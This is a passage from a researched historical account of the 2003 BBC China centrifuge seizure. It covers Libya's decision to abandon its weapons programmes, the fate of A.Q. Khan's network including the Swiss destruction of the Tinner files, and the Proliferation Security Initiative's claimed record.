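Press accounts disagree about the origin of the container that reached Libya in March 2004. The Mail & Guardian says that it came from Malaysia and stayed on board the BBC China when the ship continued to Libya. Business Recorder quotes a nuclear expert who said that it came from Turkey, and Dawn reports that diplomats also named Turkey as a source of centrifuge parts. The Mail & Guardian's account does not fit the dates well. A freighter can sail from Taranto to Tripoli in two or three days, so a container left on board in early October should have arrived that month. The IAEA's wording leaves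 unclear whether the container had been on the ship.

Tahir told the Malaysian police that the BBC China had also carried Jireh's aluminium castings and a dynamo, intended for Machine Shop 1001, and that these had gone on to Libya untouched. He also said that two weeks after the seizure he had arranged to send electrical cabinets and a voltage regulator through Dubai to Libya for Selim Alguadis, the other Turkish supplier, and that they had arrived without difficulty. The police cited both claims as reasons for scepticism about the operation, which seemed to have caught only the Malaysian goods.

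None of the IAEA's reports from May 2004, August 2004 or September 2008 mentions either delivery as Tahir described it, but parts of his story fit what the inspectors found. In August 2004 the IAEA confirmed that the network had bought motors, magnets and frequency converters for the P-2s from foreign suppliers, and its 2008 report lists Turkey among the countries involved. Alguadis's cabinets would be a natural place for such converters. Jireh's "dynamo" and castings could be a loose description of centrifuge motors and their housings. If so, his consignment may be the container that turned up in March, and Tahir was wrong about what it was for.

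The March container therefore certainly existed, and it probably came from Turkey. It is less clear whether any Turkish goods were on the BBC China, and Tahir is the only source for the October delivery of electrical equipment. He was in custody by the end of May 2004 and had reason to minimise his part, but he gained nothing obvious by admitting to another delivery after the seizure.

If a Turkish container was on board, the officials may have missed it because they asked the captain for particular containers, and their informants knew most about the goods from SCOPE. Anything the informants had not mentioned would have looked like the rest of the freight. The officials could have searched every container, but that would have taken longer and drawn attention to an operation they wanted to keep secret.

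### Whether this was a PSI operation

The American government credited the PSI with the seizure as soon as it became public. According to Dawn, a State Department spokesman, Adam Ereli, said it showed the initiative was "robust, producing results". Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, said in February 2004 that the PSI had "already proven its worth" by stopping the shipment. That September John Bolton said the seizure had played a "major, perhaps dispositive role" in Libya's decision to disarm. Boese's *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented* includes these statements and some careless errors by the same officials. Bolton once dated the seizure to late October, and in May 2005 Rice said the cargo had come from North Korea.

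John Wolf, who was assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation when the parts were seized, told Boese that the operation was "separate" from the PSI and had grown out of earlier efforts to track Khan's network. A foreign official who knew about the operation said it had been "in the spirit of PSI, but it was not a PSI operation". George Tenet, the CIA's director at the time of the seizure, wrote in his memoirs that it had "almost nothing to do with that program". Tenet had an interest in claiming credit for the CIA. Wolf's evidence is stronger because he had left the government by the time he spoke to Boese and still considered the PSI very important.

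After Wolf's denial, Rice said only that the PSI had provided the "framework for action". Her spokesman explained that other efforts had also contributed and that the initiative had been at an early stage. But in August 2005 a newspaper article under her name again called the seizure an early success of the PSI. Kerr (2005), in *Did You Get That Memo?*, joked that whoever wrote it had not heard about the new wording.

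Stephen Rademaker, an assistant secretary of state, argued that nobody could really say whether an operation among PSI countries was a PSI operation, and that any success by those countries counted as a success for the initiative. By this definition, the PSI would get credit even when it had changed nothing. The administration offered few other examples, saying that disclosing details of other seizures would endanger its sources.

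Stephen Kappes, who led the CIA's secret talks with Libya, did not share Tenet's view. He told Tobey that the PSI was "the reason they were able to put that ship into harbor". Tobey thinks the allies would almost certainly have stopped the ship without the PSI, but that it was almost certainly easier because Germany and Italy had committed to the PSI's principles. Before the initiative, he writes, American officials had too often tracked a shipment and then failed to stop it because diplomacy took longer than the shipment.

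Tobey is probably right that the ship would have been stopped even without the PSI. The intelligence work began years before the initiative, and Germany stopped aluminium tubes bound for North Korea the month before Bush announced it.

His claim that the PSI made the operation easier is plausible but harder to check, since he does not identify any step that it sped up. If it did speed one up, that step was most likely getting Italy's cooperation. Germany was connected to the ship through its owner, but Italy was asked at short notice to take in a ship and a problem that were not its own. Italy had agreed to the PSI's principles in Paris only a month earlier, which must have made it awkward to refuse.

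## Why Libya gave up its weapons programmes

On 19 December 2003, eleven weeks after the BBC China docked in Taranto, Libya's foreign minister announced that his country would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Secret talks with the CIA and MI6 had begun that spring. President Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney credited the example of Iraq. The British foreign secretary credited years of painstaking diplomacy, and Libya said it had acted of its own free will.

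### Nine months of secret talks

Libya made the first approach in March 2003. According to Tobey, Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and Libya's foreign intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, told MI6 that they wanted to "clear the air" about Libya's weapons, and asked the British to bring in the Americans. They used a channel that the intelligence services had opened to deal with the bombing of Pan Am flight 103, which killed 270 people at Lockerbie in Scotland in 1988. The message reached George Tenet, the CIA's director, the day after the invasion of Iraq began. Within a week Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, had agreed to test the offer through their intelligence services. Stephen Kappes led for the CIA and Mark Allen for MI6.

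The meetings from April to September produced little. In Geneva in mid-April, Kusa admitted that Libya had broken almost every arms control treaty it had signed. He wanted a sign of good faith but did not mention verification, and Kappes replied that he would offer nothing without it. According to *They Will Laugh at Us*, a study of American and British pressure on Libya, the secret talks were nearly exposed that morning when a former Israeli prime minister walked into the hotel's breakfast room, and Kappes's British colleague hurried the Libyans to another floor.

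Meetings in May and August ended in much the same way, except that in August Kusa invited the two officers to meet Gaddafi. Gaddafi received them in early September in an office that American aircraft had bombed in 1986. After a tirade of almost 15 minutes, he said he wanted to "clean the file". But he denied having banned weapons and would not accept inspections, only "visits" by experts.

On 7 October Allen told Kusa about the seizure of the centrifuge parts, and Libya finally agreed to a visit. American and British experts were in the country from 19 to 29 October. Their hosts talked about missiles and chemical weapons but insisted that Libya wanted nuclear technology only for electricity. Some of the Libyans seemed to suspect that Gaddafi was testing their loyalty. The experts packed their bags and threatened to leave, and got a few grudging answers.

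Kappes and Allen met the Libyans again on 20 November, in a small hotel in the English countryside. Kappes gave Kusa a CD of the CIA's Casablanca recording, in which Khan and Matuq Matuq, the head of Libya's nuclear programme, discussed centrifuges. According to a Libyan transcript that British journalists found after 2011, Kappes remarked that in other circumstances the American secretary of state might have presented such material to the UN. He also delivered a friendly message from Bush. During a second visit, from 1 to 12 December, the Libyans admitted that they had been trying to build nuclear weapons and disclosed their uranium hexafluoride and the bomb design from Khan.

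Policy officials did not join the talks until a meeting in London on 16 December. The Libyans brought a three-paragraph statement that mentioned no weapons, and took six hours to agree to name each kind. Gaddafi, still hesitant, told Blair by telephone on 18 December that he did not want to appear to have given in to Washington and feared an attack if he confessed. Blair promised that Britain and the United States would respond positively. The two governments rejected two more Libyan drafts before the two sides agreed on the text that Libya's foreign minister read out the next day.

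### What left Libya and what stayed

The first shipment left in January 2004 on an American military transport plane with its markings painted over. Tobey (2014), in *A message from Tripoli, Part 4*, reports that crews loaded 55,000 pounds (25 tonnes) of cargo in one night. The cargo included about 2 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, centrifuge rotors, documents and guidance sets for five Scud-C missiles.

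In March a freighter took away another 1,000 tons, enough to fill 55 trailers. It carried the five missiles with their launchers, 38 tons of maraging steel, the remaining centrifuge parts and a prefabricated plant for processing uranium. Libya had imported the plant's components in 1986 and apparently tested the plant only without uranium.

The chemical weapons stayed in Libya. The country declared 3,563 empty bombs, 23.62 tonnes of mustard agent and more than 3,000 tonnes of ingredients, according to Hart and Kile's *Libya’s renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles*. The Americans and British oversaw the destruction of the bombs. They were appalled to find the mustard agent in plastic jugs, in warehouses secured only by padlocks, and had it moved to a bunker in the desert.

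Donald Mahley, who led the removal, compared the work favourably with the UN's inspections in Iraq. When his team asked to see a place, the Libyans took them there, usually quickly. This is good evidence that Gaddafi had decided to give up the nuclear programme and had told his officials so.

The Bush administration made the haul sound more dangerous than it was. At a display in Tennessee that March, officials spoke of 4,000 centrifuges. In fact they had 4,000 casings, and David Albright doubted that more than two contained rotors, according to Salama, in *Was Libyan WMD Disarmament a Significant Success for Nonproliferation?*

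### Iraq, sanctions, Lockerbie and a failing programme

An explanation of Libya's decision has to fit the order of events. Libya first offered to end its weapons programmes in May 1999, according to Martin Indyk, the American diplomat who led an earlier round of secret talks. It approached MI6 in March 2003, about six months before the seizure, but did not admit to the nuclear weapons programme until two months after the seizure.

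The date of Libya's approach to MI6 is consistent with fear prompted by the Iraq war. Salama quotes Gaddafi as reportedly telling Silvio Berlusconi, the Italian prime minister, "I saw what happened in Iraq, and I was afraid." The quotation is second-hand, but Gaddafi's questions to Kappes and Blair suggest the same worry. Libyan officials have objected that they opened talks before the invasion, but this is weak evidence against the explanation because war was already clearly likely by early March.

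Libya had already disclosed its nuclear programme when American troops captured Saddam Hussein on 13 December, the day after the experts finished their second visit. Cheney's favourite piece of evidence, that Libya made its announcement days after the capture, is therefore weak. The capture made Gaddafi hesitate. *They Will Laugh at Us* argues that threats alone made him cling to the programme, because he thought the United States would use a confession as a reason to attack. Libya continued to buy from Khan even after the September 11 attacks made American threats more believable.

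The 1999 offer also weakens the Iraq explanation. Miller's *From the Shores of Tripoli* dates Gaddafi's first signals even earlier, to 1992. But nobody tested the 1999 offer. The Clinton administration wanted to settle the Lockerbie case first, did not consider the weapons an urgent threat, and suspended the talks in 2000 because it feared leaks during the presidential election. Libya had already begun receiving centrifuges from Khan, and it might have given up its old chemical weapons and kept quiet about the rest.

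Sanctions explain why Libya was interested in a deal at all. The United States had banned most trade with Libya in 1986, and much of the country's oil equipment was American. Jentleson and Whytock, in *Who “Won” Libya?*, quote the head of the national oil company as saying in 1999 that his staff had been going to junkyards for parts. By 2003 Libya was producing half as much oil as it had at its peak in the 1970s. The paper also describes a dispute in the mid-1990s between officials who wanted foreign investment and others who wanted to go on defying the West. In 1998 Gaddafi sided with the officials who wanted investment.

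The economic pressure on Libya was easing by the time it gave in. The UN suspended its sanctions in 1999, and Libya's oil revenue rose from less than $6 billion in 1998 to an average of almost $12 billion a year between 2000 and 2003. Libya spent some of the money on centrifuges. Jentleson and Whytock argue that Libya still needed American technology and investment, which it could get only if the US lifted its sanctions. That is a convincing motive, but it doesn't explain the timing, because it would have applied equally well in 2001 or 2005.

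The Lockerbie settlement helps explain why a deal became possible when it did. The victims' families had made it politically damaging for any American president to negotiate with Libya. In 1998 the United States and Britain separated the bombing case from the dispute over Libya's weapons. The UN sanctions would end if Libya settled the bombing case, but the American sanctions would remain until it gave up its weapons.

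Libya handed over two suspects in the Lockerbie bombing for trial in April 1999 and agreed in August 2003 to pay the victims' families $2.7 billion, about $10 million for each victim. The Security Council lifted its sanctions that September. According to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Vows to Dismantle WMD Program*, the United States abstained from the vote and kept its own sanctions. Libya had now seen that a concession on one dispute brought the promised reward, and its weapons had become the main obstacle to further rewards. But the settlement gave Libya no reason to reveal its centrifuges, and in September it still denied having a nuclear weapons programme.

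It is also possible that Gaddafi traded away a programme that was never going to work. Libya had no working enrichment plant, and Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, visited that December and judged that the country was years from a bomb. The Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* reports that some of the Libyan officials interviewed for it in 2005 and 2006 said there had not been much of a programme and that Libya had got a lot in return.

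Others, including Saif al-Islam and Matuq, claimed that Libya had been five years from a weapon. Both had reasons to exaggerate, since Matuq had run the programme and a larger sacrifice gave Libya a better claim to rewards. But Gaddafi probably heard similar estimates from the same people while he was deciding, and he was still paying for equipment. He would have had little reason to agonise over giving up a programme he thought worthless.

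Jentleson and Whytock conclude that force was a factor but probably not the most important one. The dates support this conclusion, because Libya already wanted an end to American sanctions by 1999 at the latest, before the war in Iraq. The Lockerbie settlement brought that within reach, and the war probably made it more urgent. None of this forced Libya to admit that it had centrifuges, and until October 2003 it seems to have hoped for a deal without doing so.

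### What the seizure added

That December, a senior American intelligence official told reporters that the seizure had not set Libya's decision in motion, since the talks had been going on for some time. A commission on American intelligence later called the seizure a "critical factor" in Libya's decision to open its programmes to inspection. The two statements are compatible, because Libya had been willing to talk for months but agreed to let experts in only after Allen told Kusa about the cargo.

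Before October, the Americans could only say that they had evidence. William Burns, the diplomat who led the talks with Libya from late 2001, told Kusa the evidence was solid but gave no details. In January 2003 Libya's foreign minister was still calling the accusations "CIA propaganda". Five containers of centrifuge parts were much harder to deny, and the Americans and British did not need to say how they had found them. The Casablanca recording, by contrast, revealed to the Libyans that the CIA had bugged a particular conversation.

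The seizure could not fully protect the sources. According to *They Will Laugh at Us*, the CIA warned Urs Tinner beforehand that Khan would probably suspect an informant. When Kappes handed over the recording six weeks later, the CIA had already put its best sources at risk, so it had less to lose by sharing it.

The seizure also made it harder for Libya to keep buying while it negotiated. Gaddafi had been looking for a deal while building the nuclear programme in case he did not get one. Neither the sanctions nor the war in Iraq had stopped deliveries, and the last shipment of parts left Malaysia five months into the talks. After 7 October the Libyans had to assume that the CIA and MI6 were watching their suppliers. They still had no rotors for the 10,000 centrifuges they had ordered, so what they had was of little use without further deliveries. One more container arrived in March 2004,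 but by then Libya was reporting such deliveries to the IAEA.

The two governments' discretion about the seizure may have mattered as much as the cargo. John Bolton, who did not know about the talks, planned a press conference to celebrate the seizure. Tenet stopped him, and Allen told the Libyans privately. Saif al-Islam later said this had reassured his father that the two governments were not looking for an excuse to attack. Saif al-Islam had an interest in describing the talks as an agreement between friends, but Libya did accept the first visit within days.

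*They Will Laugh at Us* finds that Libya consistently admitted only what the other side already knew. This fits the October visit, when the Libyans still hid most of the nuclear programme, and their fuller admissions after the November meeting. The bomb design seems to be an exception, because its discovery startled investigators. By December the Libyans may have decided that hiding something and having it found later was riskier than admitting it.

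### Hidden shells and broken promises

The United States eased its sanctions in April 2004, lifted most of the rest that September and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Even so, many of the Libyan officials interviewed for *Giving Up on the Bomb* felt cheated. The economic benefits had disappointed them, and they resented the claim that Libya had acted out of fear. They had also wanted the United States to guarantee the regime's security, which it never did. eJournal USA, an American government publication, said before Gaddafi's fall that Libya had received no specific promises and was "more secure today" because it had disarmed. Britain went further in June 2006, when it and Libya promised in a joint letter not to use force against each other.

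Gaddafi did not fully keep his side of the bargain either. After his fall in 2011, Libya's interim government found several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent that he had never declared and the American and British teams had missed. The inspectors had been thorough about the nuclear equipment, but they had no good way of finding undeclared shells. About half of the declared chemicals were also still there almost ten years after the deal. An international effort finished destroying the mustard agent in early 2014.

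According to Saif al-Islam, one of his father's greatest worries in 2003 was that Western governments might one day support a popular uprising against him. In March 2011 the United States, Britain and France began bombing his forces as they tried to crush such an uprising. Rebels killed him that October. More than half a dozen people who took part in the White House discussions told the New York Times that nobody had debated what lesson other countries with weapons programmes would draw from the intervention. Barack Obama recalls in his memoirs that a few younger staff members did warn that Iran might conclude it needed nuclear weapons, but the discussion moved on.

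Common Dreams (2013) reported that North Korea felt vindicated and that Iranian hard-liners were citing Libya as a reason to make no nuclear concessions. North Korea's government objected in 2018 when Bolton, by then national security adviser, suggested Libya as the model for North Korea, according to the publisher's introduction to Tobey's *Intelligence and Policy Community Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (2018). North Korea has since continued to expand its enrichment plants.

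The argument that a bomb would have saved Gaddafi assumes that he could have built one by 2011. If Saif al-Islam and Matuq were right, he could have had one by about 2008, but the state of the programme makes that very doubtful. That doubt hardly matters to Iran and North Korea, whose programmes were far more advanced. They saw Gaddafi give up his nuclear programme and, less than eight years later, saw two of the governments that had welcomed him back help to overthrow him.

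The phrase "Libya model" returned in April 2025, before talks between the United States and Iran. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that any agreement "must be a Libya-style deal", by which he meant removing or destroying the whole programme (Ynetnews' *Nuclear deal with Iran only if follows Libyan example, PM says*). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called such a deal a dream, according to Al Mayadeen's *Tehran rules out talks on US terms, says 'Libya-style deal a dream'*. A former Egyptian representative to the IAEA also rejected the comparison in Al Majalla's *Why Libya isn't the right model for Iran’s nuclear climbdown*. Libya had imported most of its equipment and could barely use it, while Iran had thousands of working centrifuges and its own engineers, who would still have had their knowledge if the machines were removed.

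In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. In February 2026, their strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei (*Iran says the deal to end the war requires Israel to withdraw*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Iranians who favour a bomb can now cite their own country, as well as Libya, as one that was attacked when it had no nuclear weapons.

Iran has nevertheless continued to negotiate. In a draft agreement leaked in June 2026, Iran pledged not to have nuclear weapons and the US committed $300 billion, according to Euronews' *Iran pledges no nuclear weapons as US commits $300bn, deal draft shows* (2026). In late October mediators proposed that Iran let UN inspectors visit its nuclear sites in exchange for sanctions relief, as International Business Times' *Mediators Gave Iran a Proposal to Avoid Returning to War* (2026) reports. Libya had to let the experts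 in and give up its equipment before it received anything definite. After what happened to Gaddafi, Iran is unlikely to accept the same sequence.

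## What happened to Khan and his associates

While American and British officers were negotiating with Libya in the autumn of 2003, the United States also had to decide what to do about Khan. He was a national hero in Pakistan, whose help the United States needed in Afghanistan. Pakistan never put him on trial. Courts in South Africa, Germany and Switzerland convicted six people for their part in the Libyan order, but apparently none of them went to prison after the verdict.

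### Khan's confession and pardon

President Bush met Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, in New York on 24 September 2003 and asked him to see George Tenet, the CIA's director. Tenet's memoirs, as quoted in Dawn, date his meeting with Musharraf to the same day, while other accounts give 25 September. The two men met alone in Musharraf's hotel suite. Tenet said that Khan was "betraying your country" by stealing its nuclear secrets and selling them. He laid out drawings of the P-1 centrifuge, which he said Khan had sold to Iran. He also showed Musharraf drawings of the P-2 and of a uranium plant sold to Libya, and pointed to markings that proved the designs belonged in a vault in Islamabad. He warned that the consequences would be devastating if Libya, Iran or al-Qaeda got a working bomb and the world learned that it came from Pakistan.

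Tenet gave Musharraf a way to act by describing Khan's dealings as theft from Pakistan. This cast the state as Khan's victim, so neither government had to ask in public which generals had known.

On 6 October Richard Armitage, the American deputy secretary of state, raised the matter again in Islamabad. Yourish and D'Souza report in *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets* that Musharraf later told the New York Times that Washington had given him no evidence until October. His account contradicts Tenet's but would fit Armitage's visit, which came two or three days after the BBC China reached Taranto. The State Department replied that it had been giving Pakistan information for years. Musharraf had reason to choose a late date, because it helped explain why he had not acted sooner. He did admit that he had heard suspicions about Khan in February 2000.

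Khan confessed on television on 4 February 2004, more than four months after Tenet's briefing. By then Libya had begun to hand over what he had sold it. The Dispatch's *The Lasting Legacy of A.Q. Khan* (2021) quotes him as saying, "There was never, ever any kind of authority for these activities from the government." Musharraf pardoned him, without objection from the Bush administration, and kept him under house arrest for five years. A week after the confession, Bush said that Musharraf had promised to share whatever Pakistan learned about the network. But Pakistan never let foreign investigators question Khan directly, so they depended on a government with a strong interest in what he said.

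In 2008 a new Pakistani government relaxed the house arrest, and Khan retracted his confession. He said he had not confessed freely and that Musharraf had made him a scapegoat. Neither the confession nor the retraction is reliable evidence, because he made the first under pressure and the second while trying to repair his reputation. He died of complications from COVID-19 on 10 October 2021, aged 85.

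### The sentences and the time people spent in custody

Albright and Rietz estimate that the network involved upwards of 50 key people. Besides Khan, the main people whom governments punished or detained over the Libyan order were these:

| Person | Country | Outcome | Custody or house arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan | Pakistan | Pardon, February 2004 | Five years' house arrest |
| Tahir | Malaysia | No charge | About four years in prison |
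| Gerhard Wisser | South Africa | 18 years, suspended, September 2007 | Three years' house arrest |
| Daniel Geiges | South Africa | 13 years, suspended, February 2008 | No prison term after the verdict |
| Gotthard Lerch | Germany | Five and a half years, October 2008 | Two years in prison, one of them in Switzerland |
| Urs Tinner | Switzerland | 50 months, September 2012 | Four years and two months, including almost eight months in Germany |
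| Marco Tinner | Switzerland | 41 months, September 2012 | Three years and four months |
| Friedrich Tinner | Switzerland | 24 months, suspended, September 2012 | Almost five months |

The Tinners' dates come from the Swiss Federal Criminal Court's judgment, *Urteil vom 25. September 2012* (Bundesstrafgericht, 2012). Albright and Rietz give Marco's sentence as 2.4 years, evidently a mistake for 3.4.

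In South Africa, Wisser admitted seven charges under the country's weapons and nuclear laws and two of forgery. His lawyer told reporters, "I'm very pleased because he's not going to jail" (Oneindia (2007)). But Agence France-Presse reported that Wisser gave up 6 million rand (about €600,000) and foreign assets worth more than €2.8 million, several times the $1 million commission for the job. Geiges, who was 69 and gravely ill with cancer, gave up €50,000 and about 74,000 Swiss francs, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Nuclear trial* (2008). He also promised to testify in other cases and tell the police everything he knew about nuclear smuggling.

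Six convictions among more than 50 key people is less than 12 per cent. The total is a little higher, because German courts had already punished two other people connected with the network, and other European courts had passed some milder sentences (Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate*). Those never tried include the directors of SCOPE, the British engineer Peter Griffin and his son Paul, the former head of Bikar Metal's Singapore company, several Libyans and about half a dozen of Khan's closest associates. In 2012 Albright and Rietz reported that a Turkish case was still open but that few people expected a prosecution.

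Khan's associates spent almost all of their time in custody before any verdict. The three men who spent longest in prison were Tahir, who never faced charges, and the two Tinner brothers, who had worked for the CIA.

### The Swiss government destroys its own evidence

Swiss prosecutors opened their investigation of Urs and Marco Tinner in October 2004 and extended it to their father in August 2005. According to Albright and Rietz, American officials first vouched for the family in private, and then one senior official after another pressed the Swiss to treat the Tinners favourably. The Americans also wanted Switzerland not to prosecute the CIA officers who had recruited the Tinners there. In August 2007 the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, refused to let prosecutors charge anyone with spying or illegal acts for a foreign state.

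In July 2006 the American attorney general told the Swiss justice minister that the files seized from the Tinners included plans for nuclear weapons. By November 2007 the minister was telling the cabinet that the United States wanted Switzerland to hand over the sensitive data or destroy it, and that without the evidence prosecutors would probably have to drop the case. On 14 November the cabinet ordered the destruction of everything the police had seized, about 900,000 files on more than 80 computer drives. IAEA officials supervised the work. The examining magistrate, Andreas Müller, said nobody had warned him (Inside Story).

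The Swiss president, Pascal Couchepin, said in May 2008 that the government had destroyed the plans to keep them from terrorists. Crail's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* quotes a diplomat who found this hard to believe, since Switzerland could protect billions in secret bank accounts. The diplomat suspected that the government wanted to hide the Tinners' work for Western intelligence.

*Fall Tinner* (2009), a report by the parliamentary delegation that oversees the Swiss intelligence services (the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation), called the destruction disproportionate. The cabinet had not considered the risk from the plans until 16 months after the justice ministry learned of them, and nobody had identified a specific threat. The United States had also suggested giving the plans to a recognised nuclear-weapon state, which would have let Swiss prosecutors go on using them, but the cabinet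 never discussed this. American pressure therefore explains why the bomb plans had to leave Swiss hands, but not why the business records were destroyed too. Haste is one explanation, since officials had failed to sort the files in time, and a wish to protect the CIA is another.

The destruction was incomplete. On 16 December 2008 the prosecutor in charge found a forgotten copy of the 2006 police report in his office's archive, along with 39 binders of documents from the Tinners' files. The delegation's follow-up report, in the Swiss parliament's *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010), describes the months of argument that followed. The cabinet agreed to release most of the papers, but the first 24 binders did not reach Müller until May 2009. The cabinet still intended to destroy 103 pages of bomb plans, or 58 without the duplicates, although the IAEA's representative confirmed that Switzerland could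 lawfully use them in a prosecution. It also wanted to withhold from Müller a binder about the Tinners' work for American intelligence, which makes it more likely that the wish to protect the CIA was a motive for the first destruction as well.

On 9 July 2009 Müller had the Bern cantonal police search the offices of the federal police. He seized a safe that he thought contained the keys to the files, but he did not get the files. The prosecutors were eventually able to use the papers on uranium enrichment, but only descriptions of the bomb plans. Once the judgments were final, officials destroyed the copies as well, except for a few enrichment documents that the IAEA had asked for (Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*).

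### The Tinners' plea bargain

The Tinners asked for a shortened procedure, in which the defence and the prosecution agree on the charges and the sentence. The court then either accepts the agreement or sends the case to a full trial. The Tinners admitted to 13 groups of acts, including making 1,382 valves, building test systems for cascades of 9 and 19 centrifuges, and equipping the workshop at SCOPE. The charges covered only acts up to 18 June 2003, the date of the family's contract with the CIA. Prosecutors assumed in the Tinners' favour that anything the family did afterwards was meant to stop proliferation.

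The judges thought the sentences too short, and would otherwise have given the sons five years and Friedrich, whom they considered the ringleader, considerably more. They also gave the family no credit for helping the CIA. Swiss law reduces a sentence for active repentance only if the defendant's actions were voluntary and unselfish, and the court thought the Tinners' were neither. Working for a foreign intelligence service was also an offence in itself, even though the cabinet had blocked a prosecution. The judges could not tell whether the family had really exposed or sabotaged anything, because the cabinet had destroyed the records.

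The judges nevertheless accepted the bargain. The prosecutors had told them that the case would be very difficult to prove in a full trial, and more of the charges would have expired before it finished. The judges decided that avoiding this risk justified reducing the sentences by up to a quarter. They reduced the sons' sentences by about a sixth, from 60 months to 50, but Marco received 41 months and a fine in place of the other nine. Albright and Rietz believed that the prosecutors had rebuilt a compelling case from the surviving copies. The prosecutors were much less confident, though they were defending a bargain and had reason to stress the risks.

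Another Swiss case suggests that the risks were real. Prosecutors accused an engineer of designing controls for a cascade of 64 centrifuges, on Marco Tinner's orders, between 19 June and 11 September 2003 (Bundesstrafgericht, *Urteil vom 12. November 2014* (2014)). The family had signed with the CIA the day before that period began. The prosecutors therefore accepted that Marco was working against proliferation by then, yet they charged a man who worked for him with promoting it. The engineer said that the destroyed files had included internet chats that would have cleared him. The judge did not accept this as a reason to drop the case, but ruled that missing evidence had to count in the defendant's favour. The court acquitted him (Ackermann, Bühlmann and Hirter, *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik* (2025)).

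### Why convictions were hard to get

All six convictions for the Libyan order came from plea bargains, and the Swiss engineer, who fought his case to a verdict, won.

Some of the conduct broke no law in the country where it took place. Malaysian law did not cover the centrifuge parts SCOPE made, and the police cleared the company within weeks of Khan's confession. There may also have been political reasons for clearing it. Dawn's *Malaysia silent on fate of middleman* (2004) notes that the prime minister's son and two other investors controlled SCOPE's parent company. Malaysia then held Tahir under an internal security law that required no trial, which suggests it had no ordinary charge to bring against him.

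Where there was a suitable law, prosecutors had to prove what the defendants had known. German officials considered using a law on weapons of war, which carried a maximum sentence of 15 years, against Lerch, but could not show that he had knowingly taken part in a Libyan weapons programme. They also could not try him for treason, apparently because of the terms of his extradition from Switzerland. He instead admitted to illegally exporting vacuum technology.

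The Swiss court faced a similar difficulty, since centrifuges can also make reactor fuel. It had to decide what these centrifuges were for, and reasoned that a country with as much oil as Libya was unlikely to enrich uranium for electricity. It also had a diagram from Marco's computer that his father had digitised in 2000. The diagram showed 5,832 centrifuges connected to enrich uranium to 90 per cent. Horst Pütter, an expert from Urenco, had studied a plan for a plant of the same size and estimated that it would produce almost three bombs' worth of uranium a month. At 5 SWU a machine, the output would have been closer to one bomb's worth every two months, which is still enough for a weapons programme.

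The best witnesses were abroad. Swiss investigators sent 22 requests for legal help to 17 countries, and the United States gave the court no help. Nobody could question Khan. Tahir answered questions from the Germans and spoke to the Swiss by telephone, but the Swiss court could not treat his answers as testimony because nobody had formally sworn him in. Pütter's report had the same defect.

South Africa was better placed to prosecute because its police had seized the plant and many documents. It also had a sworn statement from Johan Meyer and an affidavit from Tahir, which is listed in *South African Documents*, published by Albright's institute, ISIS. Prosecutors still settled for suspended sentences. They may have valued the defendants' cooperation more than prison terms, and Geiges was so ill that imprisoning him would have served little purpose.

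### What ended the network

The sentences came too late to have ended the Libyan trade. The first was Wisser's, in September 2007, almost four years after the BBC China docked in Taranto.

Exposure had a more immediate effect. Tahir said that the network had planned to send the South African equipment to Libya through Jordan, then considered flying it there, and gave up after the ship was seized. Police found the equipment still packed in September 2004. But another container reached Libya in March 2004, so not everyone stopped at once.

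The network survived after Pakistan forced Khan out of his laboratory in 2001, because he could still travel and his traders still had a customer. Within a few weeks in early 2004, it lost almost everything it depended on. Libya had stopped buying, and Khan was under house arrest and could no longer provide the designs and centrifuges that only he could supply. Newspapers had printed the names of his traders and their companies, so an honest workshop was unlikely to accept another order from them. Iran and North Korea were still possible customers, but Iran had its own smuggling operation and North Korea already had centrifuges to copy.

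The arrests helped keep the network from re-forming, even where they led to short sentences or none. Tahir, Lerch and Urs Tinner were all in custody by the end of 2004, and Marco and Friedrich Tinner by September 2005. Tahir had managed the orders, payments and shipping, so losing him for four years probably damaged the network more than a conviction in 2008 would have.

It is less clear whether the punishments deterred anyone else. Albright and Rietz think the Tinner case sent a strong message, but they also say that most of the people involved were hardly punished adequately. The judges could not trace much of the money that Tahir paid the Tinners, and a trader looking at their case might reasonably conclude that the risk was worth taking. Wisser's loss of more than €3 million is a better deterrent.

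There is little evidence that members of the network went back to the trade. A week after Wisser's conviction, South Africa warned that parts of the network might still be active (Mail & Guardian). Albright and Rietz wanted the American and Swiss governments to keep watching the Tinners, whom they suspected of still having centrifuge and bomb designs. Neither warning identified a new sale. A successful sale would have stayed secret, but intelligence services knew these people by name and had good reason to watch them.

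Copies of the designs are harder to track than people. The bomb plans in the Tinners' files included a Pakistani design that was smaller and more powerful than the Chinese one found in Libya, and so better suited to a missile. Crail reports that investigators also found this design on computers in Bangkok and several other cities. Nobody has established whether Iran or North Korea received it.

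## What the Proliferation Security Initiative has stopped since 2003

Khan's network collapsed in early 2004, but Iran, North Korea and Syria kept buying nuclear and missile goods from other suppliers. The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) was meant to make that trade harder. American officials have credited it with dozens of interdictions but have described only a few, so most of the record rests on their word.

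### The official count

Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice gave the first figure on 31 May 2005. She said that the United States and ten partners had cooperated on 11 successful efforts in the previous nine months, some of which kept missile and nuclear goods from Iran. *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2009), a study by former officials who had helped to create the PSI, quotes the speech. Valencia's *A Glass Half-Full* (2007) says she claimed 11 since the initiative began, which does not match the quoted text.

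In July 2006 Robert Joseph, John Bolton's successor at the State Department, said the PSI had helped to stop more than 30 shipments. According to Arms Control Today's *Interdiction Initiative Results Obscure*, he singled out only one example, the BBC China, which other officials did not regard as a PSI operation. In April 2009 an unnamed former official told the National Institute that the number was about 50. CSIS's *Counterproliferation Strategy & the Proliferation Security Initiative*, a commentary written after 2018, gives it as "at least fifty".

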